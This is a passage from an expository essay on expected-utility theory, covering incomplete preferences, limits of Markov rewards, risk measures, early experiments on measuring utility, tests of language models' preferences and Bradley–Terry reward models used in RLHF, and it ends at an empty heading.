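Completeness fails for the student torn between medicine and music. The student may care about two things, such as security and self-expression, and have no fixed way to weigh them. Suppose medicine has a utility of 5 for security and 1 for self-expression, while music has 1 and 5. A small scholarship for medicine raises its utilities to 6 and 2. The student prefers medicine with the scholarship to medicine without it, but still can't compare medicine with the scholarship to music. Medicine and music therefore weren't tied, because if they had been, the student would have preferred medicine with the scholarship to music.

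The usual reply is that the student has to choose something, and choosing freely between incomparable options can go badly. The student might give up medicine with the scholarship for music, and later give up music for medicine without the scholarship. Each exchange seems permissible, but the student ends up worse off than at the start. The student can avoid this just by remembering the first exchange and declining the second, which requires some consistency over time but not a complete ranking.

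In 1962, Aumann kept a single linear utility but required only that a better alternative get a higher number, not that an alternative with a higher number be better. The sum of the student's two utilities meets this requirement. It gives 6 to both medicine and music, and 8 to medicine with the scholarship, so anyone who reads the numbers as a full ranking will wrongly conclude that the student prefers medicine with the scholarship to music.

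We can avoid adding preferences by using a set of utilities, with x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that such a set exists for a broad class of lotteries, including those whose prizes can be any sum from €0 to €100. They assumed independence and a continuity condition stronger than Herstein and Milnor's. Their continuity condition requires that if x stays at least as good as y while both change gradually, x is still at least as good as y in the limit.

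McCarthy and colleagues ask when the weaker condition, mixture continuity, is enough for a set of linear utilities to exist. They consider any mixture set that satisfies associativity and cancellation, and they assume independence at every weight. Mixture continuity is always necessary. It is also sufficient if the mixture set has countable dimension, which roughly means that we can list the independent directions in which its members vary in a sequence. They prove that every mixture set of uncountable dimension has some ranking that satisfies independence and mixture continuity but has no such set of utilities.

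An extra axiom, countable domination, supplies the missing condition. It limits how many different sizes of preference there can be. One difference in value dominates another if some finite multiple of the first is at least as large as the second, which we can test by comparing two gambles. The axiom requires a countable list of differences such that every difference is dominated by one on the list.

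Finite histories cause no difficulty, because an agent with finitely many observations and actions has only countably many of them. Lotteries that each involve finitely many of these histories therefore have countable dimension. So if an engineer's goals are incomplete but satisfy the other conditions, a set of utilities over histories represents them, and each utility splits into rewards that may depend on the whole past.

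More than one set of utilities can represent the same preferences. Adding the average of the student's two utilities to the set leaves the preferences unchanged, because an alternative that is at least as good on both utilities is also at least as good on their average.

### Combining several rewards into one

With several rewards, many policies remain unranked, so an engineer who wants to train one agent needs a rule for choosing among them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* examines which rules can be replaced by a single Markov reward that ranks every policy in the same way, with the environment and discount fixed. If such a reward exists for a rule, then a weighted sum of the original rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, also produces that ranking. Therefore, no single Markov reward can represent a rule that isn't equivalent to fixed weights.

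This excludes strict priorities and constraints, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy meets. It also excludes ranking policies by how many rewards reach their targets or by their lowest expected reward. Ranking by the lowest expected reward protects the goal that is doing worst, but it violates independence. Policies with expected rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 2) are tied, since both have a minimum of 0. Independence requires them to stay tied when each is mixed equally with the first policy, but the first mixture is still (2, 0), with a minimum of 0, while the second is (1, 1), with a minimum of 1.

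The theorem's standard is strict because the reward must rank every policy correctly, not just put the best one first. The full ranking matters when an agent finds only imperfect policies, as in the cliff example.

Some instructions, such as "You should always be able to return to the start", depend on what the agent could have done rather than on its history. The same history may satisfy this instruction in a building with open doors and violate it in one where the doors lock behind the agent. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* calls such tasks modal. In each environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task's dependence on possibilities is trivial. To write the reward for a particular environment, the designer would have to work out in advance which states allow a return.

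### Best policies without a reward

An agent can have a best policy even if no reward represents its goals. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study tasks with finitely many observations, actions and steps. They call a policy optimal if no other policy is better from any history that could arise.

Preferences can be complete and transitive but satisfy only a weak form of independence, called consistency. If B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with C in the same proportions must leave B's mixture at least as good as A's. This allows a strict preference to become a tie, but not to reverse. These conditions guarantee a best policy that involves no randomness, though it may need to remember the whole history.

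The proof works backwards, first choosing the best available action after every history with one step left, then going back a step and choosing the best action given those later choices. An action may lead to several observations, so its value is a mixture of what follows each of them. Consistency ensures that improving what happens after one observation never makes the whole mixture worse. The proof doesn't use continuity, so the result covers strict priorities in tasks of limited length. This is useful because Shakerinava and colleagues assume in their corresponding theorem that every entry in the list has a multiplier below 1, whereas the entry for safety in their own model has a multiplier of exactly 1.

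Another example is a designer who considers some event an unacceptable risk. The designer compares two policies by expected utility if neither risks the event, and only by the probability of the event otherwise. This ranking violates full independence because the designer prefers a good safe history to a mediocre one, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with the event in the same proportion. Mixing never reverses a preference, however, so a best policy exists.

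The constrained delivery robot isn't covered, because its preference between A and B reverses after mixing. Before the coin toss, the best plan is to choose B, but after the toss the best choice is A, so no policy is optimal in both situations. Colaço Carr and colleagues use a similar example to prove that completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee an optimal policy.

An agent with limited memory may be unable to tell some equally long histories apart. To follow an optimal policy, it also needs each group of histories it confuses to have an action that is optimal after all of them.

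### Risk and the distribution of returns

Nina's choices showed that disliking risk doesn't by itself violate any of the axioms. For example, a designer can rank policies by the expected square root of the return. A certain return of 5 then has a value of about 2.24, while an even chance of 11 or nothing has a value of about 1.66, although its average return is higher.

When utility is the square root of the return, the better choice depends on how much the agent has already collected. Once it has collected 100, an even chance of 11 or nothing becomes better than a sure 5, because the square roots of 111 and 100 average about 10.27, while the square root of 105 is about 10.25. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, for a fixed discount of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all infinite histories in the same order, the return from one is a positive affine transformation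 of the return from the other. Taking the square root preserves the order but is not an affine transformation, so no Markov reward has the square root of another reward's return as its own return.

An exponential utility is a partial exception if the multiplier can vary between steps. Let G be the undiscounted return of a history h and let u(h) = 1 − e^(−G). Adding a step with reward r at the start gives

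u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−r)) + e^(−r)u(h)

This is a reward plus a positive multiple of the utility of what follows, as memorylessness requires. The reward already collected multiplies every later difference in utility by the same positive factor, so it never changes which gamble is better.

For other utilities, the agent can keep a running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls this total the stock and treats it as part of the state. In one example, each apple adds 1 to the stock, and the goal is to finish as close to zero as possible. The agent should collect three apples if its stock starts at −3, but only two if it starts at −2. In undiscounted tasks of limited length, planning backwards from the end can optimize any expected utility of the final stock.

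Some ways of measuring risk violate independence, such as subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average return. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and can then add 0 or 1. Suppose the multiple is 3. If the agent always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, for a value of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it adds 1 only after receiving 0, its total is always 1, for a value of 1. The agent therefore turns down the extra 1 after receiving 1, because removing the variance raises the value more than the extra reward would.

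Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest giving the agent more information about its past. This lets the agent follow the preferred policy, but the ranking also violates independence. It places a certain 2 above a certain 1, but mixing each equally with a certain 1 reverses the order, so a certain 1 ranks above an even chance of 1 or 2.

Conditional value-at-risk, the average return over a chosen fraction of worst cases, such as the worst half, avoids this particular absurdity. Suppose a policy returns 0 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ¼ and 10 with probability ½. The worst half consists of the returns 0 and 4, so the policy's value is 2. This measure suits a designer who cares mainly about bad outcomes, but it also violates independence. A certain return of 4 and an even chance of 4 or 10 both have a value of 4. After each is mixed equally with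 a certain return of 10, their values are 4 and 7.

An agent can still optimize conditional value-at-risk using expected utilities. Conditional value-at-risk is the highest value of c − s/p over all targets c, where s is the expected shortfall of the return below c and p is the fraction of cases that count as the worst. In the example, a target of 4 has an expected shortfall of ¼ × 4 = 1, which gives 4 − 1/½ = 2. For a fixed target, minimizing the expected shortfall is an ordinary expected-utility problem, and an agent that tracks its stock can solve it. Independence fails because the best target depends on the lottery. Mixing in a certain 10 raises the best target for the even chance of 4 or 10, but leaves 4 as a best target for the certain 4.

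*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* also examines which rankings of return distributions an agent can optimize directly by planning backwards. Two conditions are necessary, and in tasks of limited length they are sufficient. The first, which resembles consistency, is that a policy at least as good as another from every starting point must also be at least as good from a randomly chosen one. The second is that multiplying all returns by the discount must leave the ranking unchanged. Some rankings that violate independence meet both conditions in tasks of limited length. It is not yet known whether the method can optimize any such ranking in discounted tasks that never end.

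## Measuring utilities by offering gambles

Anyone whose preferences satisfy Herstein and Milnor's axioms has a linear utility, but finding its values requires observing the person's choices. Around the time the theorem appeared, two teams tried to do this by giving people small sums of real money to gamble with.

### Poker dice at Harvard

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran the first experiment at Harvard in early 1949. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes its design. The subjects were ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, who each received a dollar to play with at every session. The experimenters showed them a hand of poker dice, the odds of beating it and a prize between 2.5 cents and $5.07. A subject could refuse the bet, or roll five dice and either win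 the prize or lose 5 cents.

Mosteller and Nogee kept the odds of each hand fixed and varied the prize, because people are more used to thinking about money than about probabilities. They repeated the offers and counted a subject as indifferent at the prize that the subject accepted half the time. They set the utility of refusing at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If p is the chance of winning, indifference then means that

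0 = p × u(prize) − (1 − p), so u(prize) = (1 − p)/p

The break-even prize has a utility of 5 for a hand that subjects had a one-in-six chance of beating, and 101 for the hardest hand, which they had just under a 1% chance of beating. Each of the seven hands gave one point on each person's utility curve.

This worked for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk and the guardsmen tended to seek it. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, with one prize for beating the weaker of two hands and another for beating both. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

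The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel thought they could do better. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), they complained that the article did not state its predictions precisely enough for anyone to tell what confirming them would have shown. The formula gives a number for any break-even prize, whether or not the person has a linear utility. If four outcomes get the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the experimenter still has to check that the person finds an even chance of the first or last as good as an even chance of the middle two.

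They also objected that subjects almost always chose between gambling and not gambling, so anyone who enjoyed gambling for its own sake would have a distorted curve. Mosteller and Nogee had also assumed that people take stated probabilities at face value. Suppose someone is indifferent between not gambling and risking 5 cents for a 1/6 chance of winning 30 cents. If losing 5 cents has a utility of −1 and the person takes the chance at face value, winning 30 cents has a utility of 5. The prize is six times the stake, so utility seems to grow more slowly than money. But the same choice would fit a utility of 6 if the person treated the chance as 1/7, since 1/7 × 6 = 6/7 × 1.

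### Nonsense syllables at Stanford

In 1954 Davidson and his colleagues tested 19 male Stanford students who had signed up for jobs such as stapling and yard work at a dollar an hour. When a student arrived, the team offered him the chance to gamble with his two dollars of wages instead. If he lost everything early, he would have to staple for the remaining time without pay. (The team had secretly promised the student employment service that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.)

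To avoid relying on stated probabilities, the team needed an event that people considered exactly as likely as not. They had a die made with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because most students preferred to bet on one particular side of a coin. To test the die, they offered each student a choice between two bets with the same two prizes on opposite syllables. If adding one cent to either bet was always enough to make a student choose it, they concluded that he found the syllables equally likely. All 19 students passed this test.

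From then on, every gamble for measuring utility gave an even chance of either of two sums. If a student is indifferent between two such gambles, the two pairs of sums have the same total utility, provided he gives ZOJ and ZEJ the same weight, whatever that weight is.

The team set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at 1, then looked for the sums with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. To find the sum at −3, they looked for the loss that made an even chance of that loss or winning 6 cents exactly as good as losing 4 cents for certain, because ½ × (−3) + ½ × 1 = −1. The students almost never changed their answer when they got the same offer again, so the team didn't need Mosteller and Nogee's 50% rule. They changed the sums by a cent at a time and recorded where the student's choice switched. Here are the results for one student:

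| Utility | Sum for this student | Sum if every cent added the same utility |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Lose 15 to 18 cents | Lose 24 cents |
| −3 | Lose 10 to 11 cents | Lose 14 cents |
| −1 | Lose 4 cents (fixed) | Lose 4 cents |
| 1 | Win 6 cents (fixed) | Win 6 cents |
| 3 | Win 11 to 12 cents | Win 16 cents |
| 5 | Win 14 to 18 cents | Win 26 cents |

The ranges are wider at the ends because the team derived those sums from earlier ones, which were already uncertain.

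The team checked the scale with further gambles. For example, this student chose between a gamble with even chances of losing 4 cents or winning x and one with even chances of winning 6 or 11 cents. His utilities predicted that he would switch to the first gamble when x had a utility of about 5, which corresponds to an amount somewhere from 14 to 18 cents. Someone who compared average winnings would switch only when x exceeded 21 cents. The student switched in the predicted range.

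Fifteen of the 19 students passed all the team's checks, and 12 of those 15 had nonlinear utility curves. Of the other four, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The team retested eight students, two of them twice, after a few days to several weeks, which gave 48 comparisons between an old range and a new one. The ranges overlapped in 42 comparisons, including 23 in which they were identical. Four of the six failures to overlap came from one student, who had some difficulty with the language.

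These results are good, but they test less of the theory than they seem to. For a third of the students, the team got a different sum at −3 when they derived it a second way, so they moved it by a cent and recalculated the rest until the two answers agreed. Davidson and colleagues attributed the mismatch to a taste for gambling, which may be right, but the adjustment made this check partly a way of fitting the curve. They also left out the checks that compared a gamble with a sure sum, the comparison that matters in Allais's first choice. Because the utility measurements used only even chances, they could not show whether people treat a 1% chance or a 90% chance as the theorem requires.

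### Distorted probabilities

Once the team knew a student's utilities, they could work out the probability the student assigned to an event. They made another die that could land on only four sides and offered bets on one of them, which had a 25% chance of coming up. For five of the seven students they tested, three different sets of prizes gave compatible answers. Four of these five treated the chance as less than 25%, and the average across the five was about 21%.

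Moscati notes that earlier studies of betting had suggested that people overvalue low probabilities and undervalue high ones. Five students are too few to establish where the boundary between low and high lies. But a standard gamble gives the wrong utility if the person distorts its probability, and the size of the error depends on the anchors.

Suppose Petra's satisfaction is proportional to the amount of money she gets. She values a chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise, at the prize multiplied by a weight. A 10% chance gets a weight of 20%, a 40% chance gets 40%, and a 60% chance gets 50%. We want the utility of €20 on a scale where nothing is 0 and €100 is 1:

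| Sure sum | Best prize in the gamble | Petra's break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €100 | 10% |
| €50 | €100 | 60% |
| €20 | €50 | 40% |

According to the first row, €20 has a utility of 0.1. According to the other two, it has 40% of the utility of €50, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Petra would actually place it at 0.2. Asking her more carefully wouldn't help, because her answers are consistent with each other but violate expected utility. An experimenter can avoid the problem by using only even chances, as the Stanford team did, or by estimating the weights and utilities together.

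### Noisy choices

Mosteller and Nogee's subjects often gave different answers to the same offer. When this happens, an experimenter can estimate a person's break-even point, the prize at which they would accept the bet exactly half the time, only from how often that person accepts. If someone accepts a bet 5 times out of 10, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 19% to 81%. With 50 acceptances out of 100, it still runs from 40% to 60%, so a range of prizes could be the break-even point.

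Noise can also look like a violation of independence. Let A be a sure sum and B an 80% chance of a larger one. Dividing both chances by four gives C, a 25% chance of the smaller sum, and D, a 20% chance of the larger one. Independence implies that anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D, but many people choose A and D, a pattern known as the common ratio effect.

But dividing the chances by four divides the difference in expected utility by four, and people choose less reliably between options that are close. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the better option are proportional to that difference. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time will then pick C over D only 63% of the time. They choose A and D in 33% of trials (0.9 × 0.37), and B and C in only 6%, even though their underlying utilities satisfy independence.

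*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a count in which 78% of 143 studies fit the common ratio effect, but warns that the usual test is biased against expected utility when choices are random. It also discusses a team that asked people for valuations as well as choices and concluded that there was no systematic effect.

Real violations of independence can also be small. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that for one set of Allais-type lotteries, adjusting the mixing probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the common choices with an approximate form of independence. An adjustment of that size is less of a concern for bets of a few dollars than for gambles where the 2% is a chance of dying.

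### Intervals instead of numbers

Even someone who never makes a mistake can answer only finitely many questions. Each well-chosen standard gamble halves the possible range of a utility, so five questions narrow it from the whole 0-to-1 scale to an interval about 0.03 wide.

The intervals need only be narrow enough to predict the next choice. Suppose we know only that Maria's utility for a week in Greece is between 0.6 and 0.8, and that her utility for a weekend there is between 0.3 and 0.5. A gamble with a 10% chance of two weeks and a 90% chance of a weekend has a utility between 0.37 and 0.55, so we can predict that she will choose the week over the gamble. If the gamble instead gives an even chance of two weeks or a weekend, its utility is between 0.65 and 0.75, and we can't tell whether she will choose it or the week.

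Errors grow when we measure alternatives far beyond the anchors. If we know only that two weeks is as good as a 5% to 10% chance of a trip around the world, and otherwise staying at home, the trip's utility could be anywhere from 10 to 20.

Money is also unusually easy to measure, because people reliably prefer more of it and an experimenter can change it by a cent. In 1955 Davidson and Suppes tried to measure the utility of classical records for seven music students. The students made so many intransitive choices that even ranking their preferences was hard. Moscati suggests this was because most of them found the records too similar.

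### Asking language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and repeat each one as often as they like. They can also ask about outcomes that no experimenter could deliver. In 1942 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis dismissed experiments based on "conjectural responses to hypothetical stimuli", and almost all the evidence about language models is of that kind.

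Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. Then they fitted a bell curve of possible utilities to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², so that

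P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

To test whether the utilities were linear, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as they did for other outcomes, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The mean gap was smaller for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

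For lotteries with no stated probabilities, the gap also shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of about −0.68. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

If the gap were zero for every lottery, and the fitted utilities ranked all the lotteries correctly, they would be linear and the model's preferences would satisfy all three axioms. A gap above zero is harder to interpret, because the spacing of the fitted utilities depends on how consistently the model chooses, while the theorem's spacing is determined by gambles. Suppose a model has linear utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for three outcomes, but the fit to its choice frequencies gives 0, 0.25 and 1. An even gamble on the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the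 middle one, so its fitted utility is also 0.25, but the fitted utilities of its two prizes average 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.25, even though the model's preferences obey expected utility.

Part of the improvement with scale may also be unrelated to gambles. Smaller models' choices fit any utility less well, so their fitted values have more error on both sides of the comparison. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and later ones could behave differently.

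Indifference was also hard to detect. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 choice, which they found made the fit much better. But a habit of answering "A" could also hide a weak preference, and averaging would then make the outcomes look closer in utility than they are.

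### Newer tests of the axioms

Models often give different answers to the same question, so a test of transitivity needs a rule for when variable choices count as a preference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) stresses that variability alone doesn't show irrationality. Suppose a model ranks three options as xyz, yzx or zxy, each a third of the time. It then chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x in two thirds of cases each. The majority choices form a cycle, although every answer came from a transitive ranking.

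In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms, including textbook versions of continuity and independence. For continuity, they used a standard gamble in which the model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. A model passed if its choice switched only once. For independence, they checked whether mixing each of two lotteries with a third reversed the model's preference between them. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

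However, the prompt in the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. A model could pass by following that instruction and doing the arithmetic correctly, even if it had no preferences about risk. The sample independence question is also easy, offering a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so the question doesn't involve the trade-off between a safer prize and a larger one that Allais's choices depend on.

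Tak and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, choices between sure sums and gambles without telling it what to aim for. It usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, and it weighted payoffs almost exactly by their stated probabilities. If this holds for other models, standard gambles with different anchors should give more consistent utilities for them than for Petra. But when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled. The utilities we would infer from these choices therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

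In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. When they had access to a model's internals, they could read its scores for the answers "A" and "B" instead of estimating them from repeated choices. At the standard setting for randomness, the difference between the scores is the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other.

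All the models were averse to risk, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option within the menu, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change its score. Suppose one investment leads by 2 points, which gives odds of 7.4 to 1. If moving it takes away 1 point, it still leads, at odds of 2.7 to 1. With a lead of 0.5, the same move would reverse the ranking. The order of preferences is therefore more stable than their strength, but reading the scores as cardinal utilities requires the strength. The study also doesn't test independence in Herstein and Milnor's sense, which would require mixing each of two investments with a third. Its own "independence" axiom concerns the effect of adding irrelevant options to a menu.

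### What a good fit would show

Suppose the utilities measured with one set of gambles correctly predict a model's choices among many others, at different odds and with different anchors. We could then summarize its preferences about those outcomes in a short list of numbers and use the list to predict choices that nobody has tested. This would be true wherever the preferences came from. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices then closely matched the targets.

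Even so, the model might not pursue those outcomes when it does something other than answer questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign that it might. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these are still questions about what the model prefers.

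Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to get models to work for outcomes they preferred. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of the choices that hadn't been used in the fit. They didn't repeat the comparison between lotteries and their prizes. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

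Entries written for an outcome with high utility beat entries written for one with low utility only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written without one. The first result therefore can't be explained by saying that the models had nothing to lose by trying and so did their best for any outcome they liked. The sponsor did affect their writing when the promised outcome was harmful, as those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. The instructions in the prompt were a better predictor of the entries' quality than the fitted utilities were.

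## Rewards fitted to pairwise choices

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices. In nearly the same way, engineers fit the rewards used to train those models to choices that people, called labellers, make between pairs of responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from the PRISM dataset, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the labeller preferred that answer.

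A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links these scores to choices:

P(y chosen over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

The log-odds of choosing y equal its score minus the other option's score. The chance of choosing y is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

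Engineers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the scores assign to it. The penalty is 0.13 if the Ramaphosa answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training on one pair therefore also changes the scores of similar responses to other prompts.

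Liu and colleagues point out that such data can identify only differences between scores. Adding 100 to the scores of both answers about South Africa leaves the probability unchanged. Since labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, we can add a different constant for every prompt. But unlike a linear utility, the scores have a fixed unit, because doubling them all would turn a 73% chance into an 88% chance.

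### Gambles and wavering

Herstein and Milnor's scale comes from one person's unwavering choices between gambles, but the Bradley–Terry scale needs people to waver or disagree. If labellers pick a over b three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between their rewards is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they always pick a, every increase in the gap improves the fit, so no finite gap is best. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) makes a similar point about a related model, in which the utility behind the choice probabilities is "immaterial" when choices are deterministic.

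Duncan Luce found axioms for this type of scale in 1959, and *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) restates them. The first is that every option on a menu has some chance of being chosen. The second is that choosing from a menu gives the same probabilities as first choosing a part of the menu and then choosing from that part. Together they imply that the odds between two options are the same on every menu that contains both. If a beats b by 3 to 1 and b beats c by 2 to 1, then a must beat c by 6 to 1. Because the odds multiply, their logarithms add, as lengths do. But neither axiom involves mixtures, so a person can satisfy both without a linear utility.

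As with the holiday draw, a ranking alone doesn't determine the value of a gamble. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 for responses a, b and c give the same ranking as scores of 3, 1 and 0. An even gamble between a and c is worth 1.5 on both scales, so b is better than the gamble on the first scale and worse on the second. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a practical case in which an AI system must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre.

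Choice frequencies determine the gaps between fitted scores, but these can differ from the gaps in utility. Suppose people choose between $10, $11 and $20, two at a time, and take the larger sum 99% of the time in every pair, choosing the smaller only by mistake. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0, 3.9 and 7.8. The score gap between $10 and $11 is the same as between $11 and $20 because people choose the larger sum equally reliably in both pairs. An even gamble on $10 and $20 then has the same expected score as $11 for certain, although it pays $15 on average.

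### When the two scales agree

The scales coincide if the log-odds of choosing one alternative over another are always proportional to the difference between their linear utilities, for lotteries as well as sure outcomes. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) calls such models Fechnerian expected utility, a term that also covers models relating choice probabilities to utility differences by increasing functions other than the logistic. The paper describes them as among the most widely used models of random choice.

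This assumption has two parts. The chance of choosing x over y depends only on a difference between two numbers, and those numbers are linear utilities. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* treats the second part as a special case of the first, since choice probabilities could depend on differences between values that aren't linear in the probabilities of outcomes.

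When a person compares two options, random influences shift the perceived difference between them. *Time will tell* (2018) explains that the first part requires the distribution of these shifts to have the same shape for every pair. Comparisons of money violate this requirement because nobody has trouble seeing that $11 is more than $10, whereas a person comparing two essays with different strengths might change their mind several times, even if a lot depends on the choice.

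Comparisons between definite responses can't test the second part. If both parts hold and a, b and c have scores of 3, 2 and 0, people should choose b over an even gamble on a and c about 62% of the time, because b's score is 0.5 higher than the gamble's average. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, they should choose b about 38% of the time.

Even if we grant the assumption, the unit of utility now matters, because doubling a person's utilities makes their choices more consistent. For two standard families of utility functions for money, *Risk Aversion Reversals* proves that, however the noise works for each of two people, there is a safer and a riskier lottery for which the more risk-averse person is less likely to choose the safer one.

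### Comparing improvements on different prompts

A developer has to compare whole language models, not just single responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, treat each model as an alternative, which gives a probability to every response to every prompt. They show that if a developer's ranking of these alternatives satisfies the textbook axioms, there is a reward r(x, y) such that a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of its expected reward on each. Another reward r′ represents the same ranking exactly when

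r′(x, y) = ar(x, y) + b(x), with a above 0

The constant that Bradley–Terry leaves open for each prompt doesn't affect comparisons between models, because every model has to respond to every prompt and so receives the same constants. Similarly, a bonus per turn adds the same amount to every player's score in a game that always lasts three turns. But the scale factor a has to be the same for all prompts, because otherwise the developer would give different weights to equally valuable improvements on different prompts.

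Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100, while model B improves the wording on two others, which is worth 0.2 each. B gives the better response on two of the three prompts, but A's total is higher by 99.6.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a method that uses only the direction of each choice cannot always find the best available model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, each giving the better response to one of them. Two developers agree about which responses are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their data are identical, so any such method must select the same model for both, and one developer gets the worse model for their priorities.

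The proof assumes that people answer without error. When they make errors, the frequencies of their choices could in principle supply the missing information. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry would assign both improvements about the same difference in reward. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair, so the fitted model has to estimate each frequency from other pairs that look similar.

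Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They then fit a reward whose differences between responses match these amounts as closely as possible. They prove that, with enough data, maximizing this reward always selects the best available model. The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is as good as five improvements worth $1 each. This assumption is plausible for small amounts, though Nina's square-root utility would violate it.

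Five labellers made more than 25,000 such judgments, with no money changing hands. These took about 6–10% longer than ordinary choices. Whitfill and Slocum tested the method on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. They compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. The payment data led to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. When the two methods disagreed, the payment data led to the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33% of the time, with ties counted as correct for both.

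This is good evidence that the amounts contain information the choices lack, because the labellers' judgments of whole models provide a separate check. Other results in the paper are harder to interpret. Whitfill and Slocum argue against Bradley–Terry because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, but Bradley–Terry makes that assumption about the noise in each comparison, not about how improvements vary between pairs. They also trained a full chatbot with each method. The two chatbots produced the preferred response about equally often (52% and 51%), but the payment method did better when they weighted each case by the amount (57% against 53%). DPO did better on questions of style.

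They suggest choices between lotteries as another source of cardinal feedback. Standard gambles on responses wouldn't require utility to be linear in money.

### Signs of a strong preference

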